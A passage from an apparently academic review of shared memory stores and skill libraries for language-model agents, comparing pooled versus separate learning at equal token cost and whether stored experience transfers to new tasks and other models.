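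The steady SkillOps scores are also weaker evidence for cleaning a library than they appear. SkillOps combines automatic repairs with a planner that checks whether each skill's output fits the next skill's input. Without the repairs, it still scored 71.9% with 200 skills and 72.4% with 1,000, so there was no decline for them to prevent. The repairs added about 7.6 points at each size. Giving the cleaned library to other agents raised their scores by 0 to 2.9 points. That test used 200 skills, and according to the breakdown, the library contained no deliberate damage at that size.

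The repair rules detect visible signs such as identical contents or missing checks, the same signs that the artificial damage produces. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can miss subtler conflicts and that tests need records from agents that have been in use for a long time. No agent wrote any of these skills from its own attempts, so errors could not spread from one entry to the next.

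### Unreliable judges and shared stores

Filtering works best when a system can compare the result with a known answer or inspect it directly. Compared with a store that never grew, the driving agent did 8 points worse when it stored everything and 10 points better with a strict filter. Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld agent also improved while storing only successes. A success can still be a poor example for other tasks, and it can go out of date. Preventing these problems takes further checks each time the agent uses the entry.

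Much less is known about work with no answer key, such as a research report or advice to a customer. Xiong and colleagues' weak judge helped one agent, hurt another and made almost no difference to the third. The study compared only two judges per agent, so it doesn't show how accurate a judge must be for growth to continue. To test this, an experimenter could start with correct verdicts and reverse a known share of them at random. The results might still be too optimistic, because a model that judges its own kind of work may repeatedly approve the same mistake, and experience-following would then lead agents to keep repeating it.

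These results come mainly from single agents, so they apply to pooled stores only if agents follow each other's entries about as readily as their own. The hand-written histories offer some evidence that they do, since agents copied a checking step they had not taken themselves, although the conversation presented the step as their own. A pooled store's filter also has to catch bad entries from every contributor, because one bad entry can reach every agent that reads the store. This may explain why sharing agents' own attempts, including their mistakes, helped so little in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

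Pooling could make bad entries easier to identify, because with more agents reading the store, each entry would get its first five results sooner. Contributors with different models might also make different mistakes, so a correct entry from one could compete with a wrong entry from another. If they all use the same model, they are more likely to repeat each other's errors.

An entry's average result is a good guide only if the agents reading it work under the same conditions. Suppose half the agents sharing a store use the old version of Xu and colleagues' calendar and half use the new one. An entry that always works in the old version and never works in the new one would succeed half the time overall, so a filter with a 70% threshold would delete it for everyone. To prevent this, the store would have to record where each entry applies, and agents would have to act on that information. When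 Xu and colleagues labelled a file of outdated notes with the version it came from, success rose only from 72% to 77%.

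## Whether pooling beats separate work at equal cost

Even a store of accurate, current entries has to improve results enough to justify the computation spent on it. Beating a single agent does not show this, because extra attempts can raise scores without any sharing. If an agent without memory succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of four such agents succeeds when they never communicate. Four agents with a shared store that solve the task 60% of the time as a group would double the single agent's success rate but do worse than the four separate agents.

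The fair comparison depends on whether the agents share one problem or have their own tasks. If they all work on one problem and a program can check their answers, only the best answer matters, so the pool has to beat the best of the same number of separate attempts. If each agent has its own tasks, the pool has to raise the average score above that of the same number of agents learning alone.

Few of the studies discussed so far make either comparison. In Yamanaka and colleagues' study, ten agents sharing an ExpeL store only matched one agent that made the same total number of attempts. Kim and colleagues' agents took fewer steps per task with a shared store, but the step counts exclude the work of filling the store.

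### One long run against six fresh starts

*EdgeBench* provides a control of this kind for a single agent. Its tasks allow at least 12 hours of work, and the agent can submit repeatedly to a hidden grader. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 17 of the tasks in a continuous 12-hour run, keeping its files and all the feedback. It also made six fresh two-hour attempts at each task, with nothing carried over and only the best score counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average and the fresh attempts 36.1.

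Repeated luck can't explain the 6.9-point gap, because the fresh starts had more independent chances in the same total time. But each restart also discarded unfinished work, so the agent had to rebuild a program before it could improve it. The gap therefore reflects both what the agent had learned and what it had already built, and a store of lessons would supply only what it had learned. The two sides also ran for the same number of hours but may not have used the same number of tokens.

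A long run may help less with other models. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, an EdgeBench task that involves classifying the nodes of a graph. Its average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. With the same total agent-hours, keeping the best of several separate six-hour attempts scored higher than using twelve-hour attempts.

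### A measure of what peers add

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) makes the most careful comparison for a group. Each agent has its own tasks and earns reward only on them. In each round it can improve its own options, copy what a peer used in the previous round, or skip learning, and then it acts. Nobody instructs the agents to cooperate. Thinking, searching, copying and acting all use tokens from the same allowance.

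Let J(C) be the average reward per agent at the point where the whole group has spent C tokens. The social advantage is

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

The solo group has the same number of agents and the same model, but its members can't observe each other. Both groups can search in parallel, so a positive ΔJ(C) can't come from dividing the work among more agents. C includes the tokens used to find each copied skill, counted once, when an agent discovers it. If ΔJ(C) is positive, the exchange between agents achieved something they would not have achieved separately with the same number of tokens.

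Jha and colleagues distinguish this from efficiency, which they measure as reward per token over a whole run. In their example, a student who works alone scores 80% on an exam after five hours of study and 82% after ten. Another student learns from a friend, stops after five hours and also scores 80%. The second student gets 16 points per hour and the first only 8.2, but only because the second stopped earlier. The friend did not help the student learn more in the same time.

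### Ten agents choosing among 25 options

The first experiment used a 25-armed bandit, which is like a row of 25 slot machines with different average payouts. Ten agents played for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent had 4,096 tokens to think, optionally look at a peer's last choice and payout, and pull an arm. Unused tokens did not carry over, and an agent that ran out before pulling an arm earned nothing. The researchers repeated the game with eight sets of payouts.

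They first checked that the peers' choices contained useful information. UCB, a standard algorithm, picks the arm with the highest average payout so far plus a bonus for rarely tried arms. A social version uses the same rule first to decide whether to learn from a peer, and from which one, and then to choose an arm. The social version earned 25.7 more per agent over the 100 rounds than the solo version (standard error 2.9), mainly because it found good arms sooner. Neither version uses tokens, so their costs are equal by this measure.

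Three language models did not show the same benefit. The table gives the difference between groups that could observe peers and groups that couldn't, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Model | Reward per round at equal tokens, ΔJ(C) | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6 ± 13.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8 ± 11.6% |
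| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9 ± 7.8% |

All three models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token when they could observe peers, but only GPT-OSS-20B's drop is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the differences at equal tokens is significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With eight sets of payouts, it could reliably detect only effects of about 3.2 standard errors, or at least one unit of reward per round. The algorithm gained an average of 0.26 per round. Qwen and Ministral could have gained that much from their peers, and the experiment would probably have missed it. A gain of that size is unlikely for GPT-OSS-20B.

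The agents generally copied good choices. When GPT-OSS-20B agents had both a copied arm and one they had found themselves, the copied arm was better than their own best in 93% of pulls. They failed because the group soon settled on a few good arms and stopped looking for better ones, and because some agents used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to copy that they had none left to act. Qwen's agents completed 81% of their pulls when they could observe peers and 98% when they couldn't.

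Jha and colleagues then tried to fix each problem in both the social and solo groups. Reserving half the tokens for the pull raised completion among Qwen's social agents by 19.5 percentage points. Forcing agents to try an unfamiliar arm on a random 15% of turns made GPT-OSS-20B's social agents use more of the arms. Neither change gave social groups a reliable advantage, because the solo groups could benefit too. Forcing Ministral's agents to try unfamiliar arms raised earnings per round by 1.03 for solo agents but only 0.33 for social agents.

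Less independent search doesn't always reduce reward. In a version of the game with an effectively unlimited supply of arms, all three models made fewer independent discoveries when they observed peers. GPT-OSS-20B still earned 0.82 more per round with peers (standard error 0.47) when payouts were fixed. The difference fell to 0.05 when payouts changed every 25 rounds.

Another test shows that the choice of baseline matters. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight written procedures. At first, agents with peers could copy better procedures while solo agents had to keep the one they started with, and the social groups did better. When Jha and colleagues let solo agents adopt any of the eight procedures on their own, most of the advantage disappeared. A pool can therefore look valuable simply because the experimenter denied solo agents access to the same material.

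### Agents that write and copy skills

The second experiment is closer to a growing store, because agents could write and revise their own skills. It used IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Groups of five agents started from the same skill file and learned for 49 rounds on the same 100 training examples. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one on the training examples, leave its library alone or, in the social groups, copy the skill a peer had last used. A program called OpenEvolve proposed and scored the revisions. The final measure was the share of 200 held-out examples on which an answer satisfied every constraint.

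Jha and colleagues ran six groups per condition with each of two models. The table again gives the social groups' results minus the solo groups' results.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at equal tokens, ΔJ(C) | +0.14 ± 0.35 points | +0.98 ± 0.85 points |
| Average accuracy during learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 points | +1.31 ± 0.61 points |
| Final accuracy | −0.58 ± 0.88 points | +0.95 ± 1.15 points |
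| Tokens spent on learning | −17.3 ± 2.1 million | −1.7 ± 3.3 million |
| Rounds in which social agents copied | 35.9% | 8.4% |

Neither advantage at equal tokens is statistically significant. With six groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +1.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from −1.2 to +3.2 for GLM. In an earlier test, letting a single agent write skills raised its accuracy by about six points with either model. The GLM interval therefore includes both a small loss and a benefit from peers about half as large as that six-point gain.

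The researchers also matched token use only approximately. They took the lower of the two final token counts in each pair and estimated accuracy at that point from four checkpoints, rather than giving both groups the same budget in advance.

All the agents trained on the same examples, so a copied skill gave them the benefit of a peer's search but no experience of unfamiliar tasks, which is one of the main attractions of a pooled store. Hu and colleagues' web agents gained most from sharing on websites missing from their own stores, and IFBench offered no such opportunity. The agents also pursued only their own rewards, and all the agents in a group used the same model. A system that rewarded some agents for exploring, or mixed models with different strengths, might do better. The study used only two models and one benchmark for skill writing, so it's unclear how common the result is.

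### Fewer independent discoveries

The agents did build on each other's work. By the last round, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS-120B's social groups, and 57% in GLM's, had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. Compounding would require such chains, but at equal cost they did not lead to clearly better skills. Final skills had also gone through about as many revisions in social groups as in solo groups, averaging 3.5 and 3.7 for GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 and 5.7 for GLM.

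The social groups lost most of their variety. Jha and colleagues traced each skill back to the first revision of the shared starting file and counted skills descended from the same revision as one lineage. Five solo agents ended with about five lineages, one each, while the social groups averaged 1.0 with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.3 with GLM. Skills within a lineage can still differ, but they may all keep a weakness from the original discovery, and no agent is developing an alternative.

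A lineage can take over by chance, without being the best. Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen agent replaces its skill with that of a randomly chosen peer. If N agents start with different lineages, only one lineage will remain after an average of (N − 1)² steps, which is 16 for a group of five. GPT-OSS-120B's groups copied about 88 times per run and GLM's about 20 times. This is only a rough comparison, because the real agents kept their old skills after copying and could return to them. But it suggests that frequent copying could have removed most of the variety even if all the lineages had been equally good.

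### Lower costs and faster learning

The same experiments also found a benefit for GLM, whose social groups were on average 1.3 points more accurate than its solo groups over the course of learning, although the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. Part of this lead was present at the start. Measured from each group's starting accuracy, the lead was 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.75 after accounting for the limited number of test examples, so the evidence for faster learning is only suggestive.

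The saving is much clearer for GPT-OSS-120B, whose social groups used a third fewer learning tokens and finished with similar accuracy. Some of the saving comes from the experiment's rules, because agents had to test every new revision on all 100 training examples, whereas a copied skill came with its score. Real skill stores can offer the same saving if agents trust the recorded scores instead of retesting.

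Simple copying rules saved even more learning tokens. Jha and colleagues replaced the model's choice of when to copy with either the UCB rule or a random choice between revising and copying one of the four peers. OpenEvolve then chose which skill to use. These groups used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents that OpenEvolve controlled completely, and their final accuracy stayed within 1.03 points of the solo agents' accuracy. Most of the saving comes from revising less often, since an agent that chooses at random among itself and four peers revises in only one round out of five.

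At equal tokens, both rules did better than the solo agents on average. With GPT-OSS-120B, UCB gained 0.8 points and random copying gained 0.6. With GLM, the gains were 3.3 and 1.6. Only random copying with GLM gave a statistically significant gain (1.56 ± 0.36), which would remain significant after correcting for these four comparisons. This result is the study's best evidence that a group can learn more than separate agents using the same number of tokens. It also suggests that the models' own decisions about when to copy were part of the problem. UCB's more elaborate way of choosing peers had no clear advantage over random choice, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' skills very similar.

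The timing of copying also mattered. Jha and colleagues had each agent copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. With GLM, spreading the copies out raised final accuracy by 2.4 points over copying early (standard error 0.5) and by 3.0 points over working alone (standard error 1.1). With GPT-OSS-120B, the difference between the schedules was 1.2 points (standard error 1.3). Early in the run, peers had little to offer, and about a fifth of the copies were of the starting file, which every agent already had. Among GLM's later copies, the share was 4%. The test fixed the number of copies but not the total tokens, so the gain over working alone doesn't measure ΔJ(C).

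All of these savings come from groups of five. The tokens spent on a discovery matter less as more agents use it. If a hypothetical store took 50 million tokens to build and reading it saved 5,000 tokens per task, it would break even after 10,000 tasks. A service with thousands of agents would reach that point quickly if the entries stayed accurate and suited its users' tasks.

### Teams that share work on one problem

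Pooling has looked better when agents work together on one problem and a program scores every attempt. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B agents 12 difficult tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and writing a computer-checkable proof of a theorem. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Each team of ten agents shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored, often with tags such as WIN and FAIL. The forum pooled experience only within a single task.

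With the same number of agent-hours, a team of ten had a higher average score than the expected best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. On the graph task mentioned earlier, the team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten separate agents 69.1. With 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by an average of 27%. The average gain falls to 12% without the theorem, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best separate agent 19.0.

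One team of 100 was much less effective. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, ten separate teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher. They explain this with a simple formula for the expected best score when B agents form teams of size k:

V ≈ μ_k + σ_k √(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ_k is the average score of a team of size k and σ_k is the standard deviation between teams. Sharing can raise the first term. The second term is the benefit of running several teams and keeping the best, which falls to zero when all agents join one team. A single large team therefore needs a much higher average to compensate, but average scores fell on all four tasks as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. Agents tended to copy a teammate's best solution, which can make a large team converge on one approach, much as Jha and colleagues' groups did. Separate smaller pools preserve some independent search.

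The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and it correctly predicted whether teams would win on only nine of the 12 tasks. The team results also come from few runs. Ten-agent teams had 10 or 11 runs per task, so the expected best of ten is close to the best score that any run reached. Larger teams had one to five runs at each size. In the largest teams, the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, so agents may have missed useful older ones.

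Each post in these teams was about the exact problem its reader was trying to solve, an advantage that a store of past tasks can't provide. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. The comparison shows that sharing partial solutions can beat separate attempts, but it doesn't test whether the posts would help with another task.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents also gained from sharing evidence on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A team of three solved as many games as 13 independent agents, and a team of five solved as many as 33. The gains appeared only after an initial period in which coordination hurt more than it helped, and it is unclear whether they would hold up when feedback is sparse or unreliable.

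Other comparisons at equal computation found little benefit from teamwork. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a team of agents beat a single agent on 11 benchmarks, but a single agent made to produce as many output tokens as a team of eight achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents that never communicated, with a model selecting one of their answers, also came close to the team overall and beat it on five benchmarks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with assigned roles to a single agent after both had been improved using the same number of model calls. The team's success rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher (p = 0.80), and the team only tied with the single agent when it had two to three times as much computation. These studies tested ways of organising a team, so they are less direct evidence about shared stores.

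The result can also depend on whether a study compares elapsed time, practice episodes or total agent-hours. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), four agents with a shared workspace learned to make toast in 4.9 hours and scored 92.2%, while a single agent took 13.7 hours and scored 63.3%. The four agents needed fewer practice episodes, but if they all worked throughout, they used 19.6 agent-hours, about 43% more than the single agent. The published comparison covers only one task. It also has no group of four agents practising separately, so it doesn't show how much the shared workspace contributed.

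## Whether the gains reach new tasks and other models

Many of the stores behind the highest scores so far held experience of the same tasks that agents then attempted, as did the forum posts that helped Wang and colleagues' teams. In ordinary use, the tasks keep changing and the model occasionally changes too, so it matters how well gains carry over to new tasks and models.

Researchers can test how far the gains carry over in four ways. In the easiest test, an agent attempts the same task again. A harder test gives it a new task of a familiar type, such as another spreadsheet to edit. The third moves it to a new domain, for example from programming puzzles to machine-learning experiments. The fourth changes the backbone model that reads the stored experience, and researchers can combine it with any of the other three.

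A store that passes only the first test soon stops helping in a changing workload. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of incoming tasks repeat earlier ones, and the store raises success on those by 30 percentage points but does nothing for the rest. Overall success rises by 3 points, and once the store covers the repeats, further experience adds nothing. If the store also raised success on the other 90% of tasks by 5 points, the total gain would be 7.5 points and could keep growing as the entries improved. A repeated task can also become a new one when a service changes, as with the renamed calendar fields. If a replacement model can't use the old entries, its users have to start again.

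### The same tasks again

*Synergy* also reports gains from repeated passes through the same tasks on OpenRCA, a benchmark for diagnosing faults in running systems, as it did for software bugs. Over eight passes, a single agent's accuracy rose from 11.9% at first to 29.6% at its best. The summary table omits the last score. The text describes the curves as rising steadily, which would make the last score the best, but it gives no final figures. Whether or not the last score was the best, this result, like *XferAgent*'s repeated passes, is evidence about familiar tasks.

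*Synergy* also tests a new agent that is given records of another agent's earlier runs on the OneMillion Benchmark, a collection of knowledge work in areas such as law and healthcare. The new agent received the records before its first task on the same benchmark. Its average score was 48.4, compared with 20.6 for an identical agent without the records. Its pass rate was 23.5%, compared with 3.8%, and it scored below zero on 3.8% of tasks, compared with 21.3%.

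Those gains are very large, but the records probably included attempts at the same tasks, since each pass in these experiments covers the full task set. The test shows that an agent can benefit immediately from records of runs it took no part in, which is useful to anyone running many agents. It provides little evidence about whether the records help with unfamiliar tasks or whether one model's records help another model.

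### New tasks of a familiar type

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) measured how much of the gain from practice remains on new tasks. The study tested five methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's skills. Some contrast successful attempts with failures, others merge lessons from many attempts, and one edits a single document, keeping only edits that pass a check on separate validation tasks. For comparison, the study included a skill that the model wrote once and never revised, and an agent with no skill.

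Every agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and learned only from its own practice. Each method had at most 20 rounds, usually with 40 training tasks and 20 validation tasks. The researchers then froze the final skill and tested it on 17 to 40 new tasks per benchmark. They measured all gains against the agent with no skill, which matters because some test sets were harder than the training sets.

Testing six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results. In 21 of them, the skill improved performance on the practice tasks, by 8.4 points on average. The same skills improved performance on the new tasks by 4.5 points, so a little over half of the improvement carried over, though the amount varied greatly between benchmarks. The table covers only the skills that improved performance on the practice tasks.

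| Benchmark | What was new in the test | Skills that improved in practice | Average gain in practice | Average gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Spreadsheets | 6 of 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repositories | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical specialties | 6 of 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| RBioBench Clinical | Clinical-trial analyses | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
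| RBioBench Omics | Bioinformatics analyses | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| SciVisAgentBench | Families of scientific data | 1 of 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Piao and colleagues count five skills that kept their whole gain, thirteen that kept part of it and three that kept none. Those categories are fragile because there were so few test tasks. Three of the five were HealthBench skills whose gains on new tasks exceeded their gains in practice by 0.4 points or less, and a fourth kept its whole gain only because of one extra success among 17 tasks. The averages for the first three benchmarks are more informative. Similarity between practice and test tasks doesn't obviously explain these averages, because skills kept nearly all of their gain on unfamiliar medical specialties but only a third on new spreadsheets.

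Across all 36 results, including skills that didn't help during practice, the average gain on new tasks was only 1.6 points, and ten skills made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill. The five self-evolving methods gained 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the skill written once. Without GEPA, which performed poorly, the self-evolving methods averaged 2.6. Up to twenty rounds of practice gave at most a slight advantage over writing the skill once.

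One run of the method SkillOpt shows that an edit can raise success in practice while lowering it on the test tasks. In the second round, SkillOpt added general checks to a skill for writing data-analysis programs, such as verifying the number of rows and columns. Success rose by 2.5 points in practice and 10 on the test tasks. The skill also said to create a summary file when the task required one, and in the ninth round SkillOpt changed this to creating one every time. Success rose by another 5 points in practice but fell by 5 on the test tasks. The new rule suited the tasks that had just failed, but the practice score did not show that it was too broad.

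A language model that read only the finished skills ranked 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the test results. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit, and judged both of SkillOpt's edits harmful. Because a growing store changes one edit at a time, this limits how well a model can filter changes by reading them.

Piao and colleagues' own method, GSO, keeps a general guide to writing skills and uses it to write a new skill for each task, which the agent then discards. GSO scored highest on all six benchmarks, 4.3 to 22.5 points above the best existing method. Unlike the other methods, however, it also checks its output at test time and can retry once. On SciVisAgentBench it scored 5 points below the no-skill agent during practice but 11.7 points above it on the test, so the test gain can't have carried over from practice. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison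 doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

### Coding experience from other domains

Many kinds of coding tasks require an agent to inspect files, run commands and check results, so lessons about those habits might apply in other domains. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested this on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming exercises to software repair, machine-learning research and the replication of scientific papers. For each benchmark, the store held only entries from the other five, and the agent received three of them at the start of each task. In the main tests, each model used a store built from its own runs, so experience was not pooled across models.

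General lessons raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 2.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder. Out of 491 tasks, that is 18, 13 and 9 more solved. The standard error of each difference would be about 3.2 points if the runs with and without memory were independent samples. It is probably smaller because both runs used the same tasks, and all three models improved, but the effect is small. Success on a single attempt rose by between 1 and 2 points.

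Most of the declines came when GPT-5-mini was given more detailed entries. With whole trajectories, its success rate fell from 31.5% to 27.0% on TerminalBench2, a set of command-line tasks, and from 66.7% to 58.3% on MLGym-Bench, the machine-learning tasks. Workflows caused the same drop on MLGym-Bench, but it amounts to only one task out of 12. Summaries lowered its score by one point on Aider-Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. General lessons did not lower GPT-5-mini's score on any benchmark, but they lowered DeepSeek's by one point on Aider-Polyglot.

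Kim and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and identified three types of failure. They present their worked cases separately, but each fits one of the types reasonably well.

In "domain-mismatched anchoring", an entry looks relevant but leads the agent to make false assumptions about the new task. One agent followed commands from a stored attempt at predicting house prices, and they caused an error in the new environment.

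"False validation confidence" means that an agent relies on a superficial check and overlooks what the task requires. For example, an agent training a program to navigate mazes retrieved advice to check that the necessary files exist before starting a long experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed.

In the third type, "misapplied best-practice transfer", an agent uses a successful routine where it doesn't belong. One agent had a workflow for creating a complete source file in R. It applied this workflow to a C++ project and overwrote existing files without checking how they were organised.

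The successes mostly came from working habits. GPT-5 classified how memory entries had helped in tasks that the agent solved only with memory, and specific algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the contributions. Other categories included testing a change before submitting it, working around missing software and following the benchmark's submission rules. This explains why general lessons transferred best. The domains also overlapped, because the agent used the same command-line framework on all six benchmarks and could learn its quirks on any of them.

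Average success on three benchmarks also rose as Kim and colleagues increased the pool from a quarter of its entries to a half, three quarters and the whole. They attribute this to a better chance of finding a relevant entry. On that explanation, the gain comes from wider coverage, as it does on the ALFWorld curve in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, where entries from other types of chore also helped.

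### One model's store in another model's hands

Earlier results on transferring experience between models were encouraging. In *FLEX*, every such transfer improved the score. Kim and colleagues found smaller benefits on three of their coding benchmarks, where entries written by another model raised single-attempt success by 0.3 to 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 to 2.8 for a model's own entries.

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found cases where another model's stored experience hurt performance. They gave two small models advice drawn either from the attempts of the larger Qwen2.5-32B or from the small models' own attempts. The models used code to solve mathematics problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval). The figures are percentages of problems solved.

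| Reader and benchmark | No store | Own store | 32B model's store | Contrast of own attempts | Contrast with 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.4 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP | 47.9 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 42.7 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 23.6 | 42.4 |
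| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 73.0 | 63.2 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MBPP | 37.0 | 47.1 | 35.8 | 51.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 48.8 |

The 32B model's store lowered Llama's score on three of the four benchmarks. Llama lost 8.6 and 16.4 points on the mathematics problems, which is too much to attribute to chance with 500 problems each. The store lowered two of the smaller Qwen model's scores and slightly raised the other two, and the drop on MATH500 was only eight problems. The store improved the 32B model's own score on all four benchmarks, so its advice was not useless.

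Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to advice that mixes knowledge about the task with the habits of the model it came from, such as its preferred way of solving a problem. A smaller model may also be unable to carry out a method that works for a larger one. But a poor match between models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's own store lowered its GSM8K score by almost 10 points.

MemCollab is designed to remove the habits by comparing two models' attempts at the same problem. It treats the stronger model's attempt as the better example unless only the other model's attempt is correct. This means that when both models fail, the stronger model's wrong answer is still used as the better example. The stronger model then writes down what the better attempt did well and what the other did wrong, as a principle to follow and a mistake to avoid. For a new problem, the agent retrieves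 entries from the same category, such as probability.

With this store, both small models beat their no-memory baselines on every benchmark, and the 32B model improved too. Most of the 7B model's improvement came from contrast itself rather than from the second model. A store built by contrasting two of its own attempts raised its average over the four benchmarks from 57.1% to 67.5%, and using the 32B model's attempts raised it to 71.6%. The second model accounted for more of the improvement for Llama, whose average rose only from 41.7% to 45.0% when its own attempts were contrasted, but reached 53.9% when they were contrasted with the other model's.

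These results show that two models can build a store that suits both, but not that it would suit a third, because each agent reads only entries from comparisons that included its own model. Adding a new model therefore means running it on the training problems and writing new entries. When Chang and colleagues added Llama to a store built by the two Qwen models, MATH500 scores fell by 0.2 points for the 7B model and rose by 1.2 for the 32B model. Llama scored 43.2%, compared with 42.4% with only the 32B model as a partner. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that a third contributor does no harm, but caution against expecting better performance simply from adding more contributors.

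### Knowledge that agents debate before passing it on

In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a pooled store in which agents discuss their experience before a model distils it. Each agent is a fresh copy that attempts one task, then posts what it tried and what the evidence suggests. Agents then compare findings across tasks on a shared forum, where they must cite an earlier post and agree with its claim, disagree with it or combine it with others. Finally, a model condenses the discussion into notes on each unsolved task and a set of general notes, and the next generation of agents reads both.

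In one visual puzzle, an agent assumed that a marker above a rectangle meant the rectangle should stay unchanged. Its answer was wrong, and it advised other agents not to assume that markers control the movement or size of shapes. A second agent disagreed, citing a puzzle where a marker did determine which way a shape moved. The distilled notes therefore rejected only the assumption that had failed and listed other roles a marker might play. In the next generation, a fresh agent solved the puzzle by extending the rectangle towards the marker.

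Debate didn't always lead to a solution. Agents failed two versions of a programming exercise in the first generation, then solved one in the second and the other in the third. Another exercise remained unsolved after ten generations of argument about how cells on a hexagonal board connect. Explicit disagreement was also uncommon, appearing in 73 of 1,354 cross-task discussion posts from one set of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

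After ten generations, agents using Haiku had solved 86.7% of 50 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 82.7% of 50 harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 68.0% of the Polyglot programming exercises and 64.0% of a set of software repair tasks. HyperAgents, a system that improves by rewriting its agents, scored between 42% and 70% on the same benchmarks and cost more to run.

Each generation attempted only the tasks that earlier ones had failed, so those totals count every task solved so far, like the scores from ExpeL's retries. They don't measure how good the agents were in the tenth generation. Agents with an 18% chance of solving each puzzle would reach about 86% after ten independent tries without learning anything. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, and the marker example suggests that the notes did help, but the totals don't show how much.

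A separate test is more useful because it used new tasks, 20 per benchmark. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that both Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini had failed in a preliminary run. They gave each model the general notes from the tenth generation, with no further discussion. A model adapted the notes into a short memo for each task. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

| Benchmark and reader | No notes | Notes from GPT-5.4-mini | Notes from Haiku 4.5 |
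|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Polyglot, Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

All eight combinations improved, including the four in which a model read notes from the other model's agents. Haiku did at least as well with GPT-5.4-mini's notes as with its own. Neither model had helped write the other's notes, as MemCollab's readers had, so this is a more direct test of whether the gains carry over to a different model.

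The gains range from two to twelve extra successes in 60 attempts, and the repeated runs used the same 20 tasks, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. Writing a memo also adds a round of reasoning about the task before the agent starts, which may account for part of the improvement. The new tasks came from the same benchmarks as the old ones, so the test covers new tasks and a different model but no new domain. It also used only the notes from the tenth generation, so it doesn't show whether agents would have done just as well with notes from the second.
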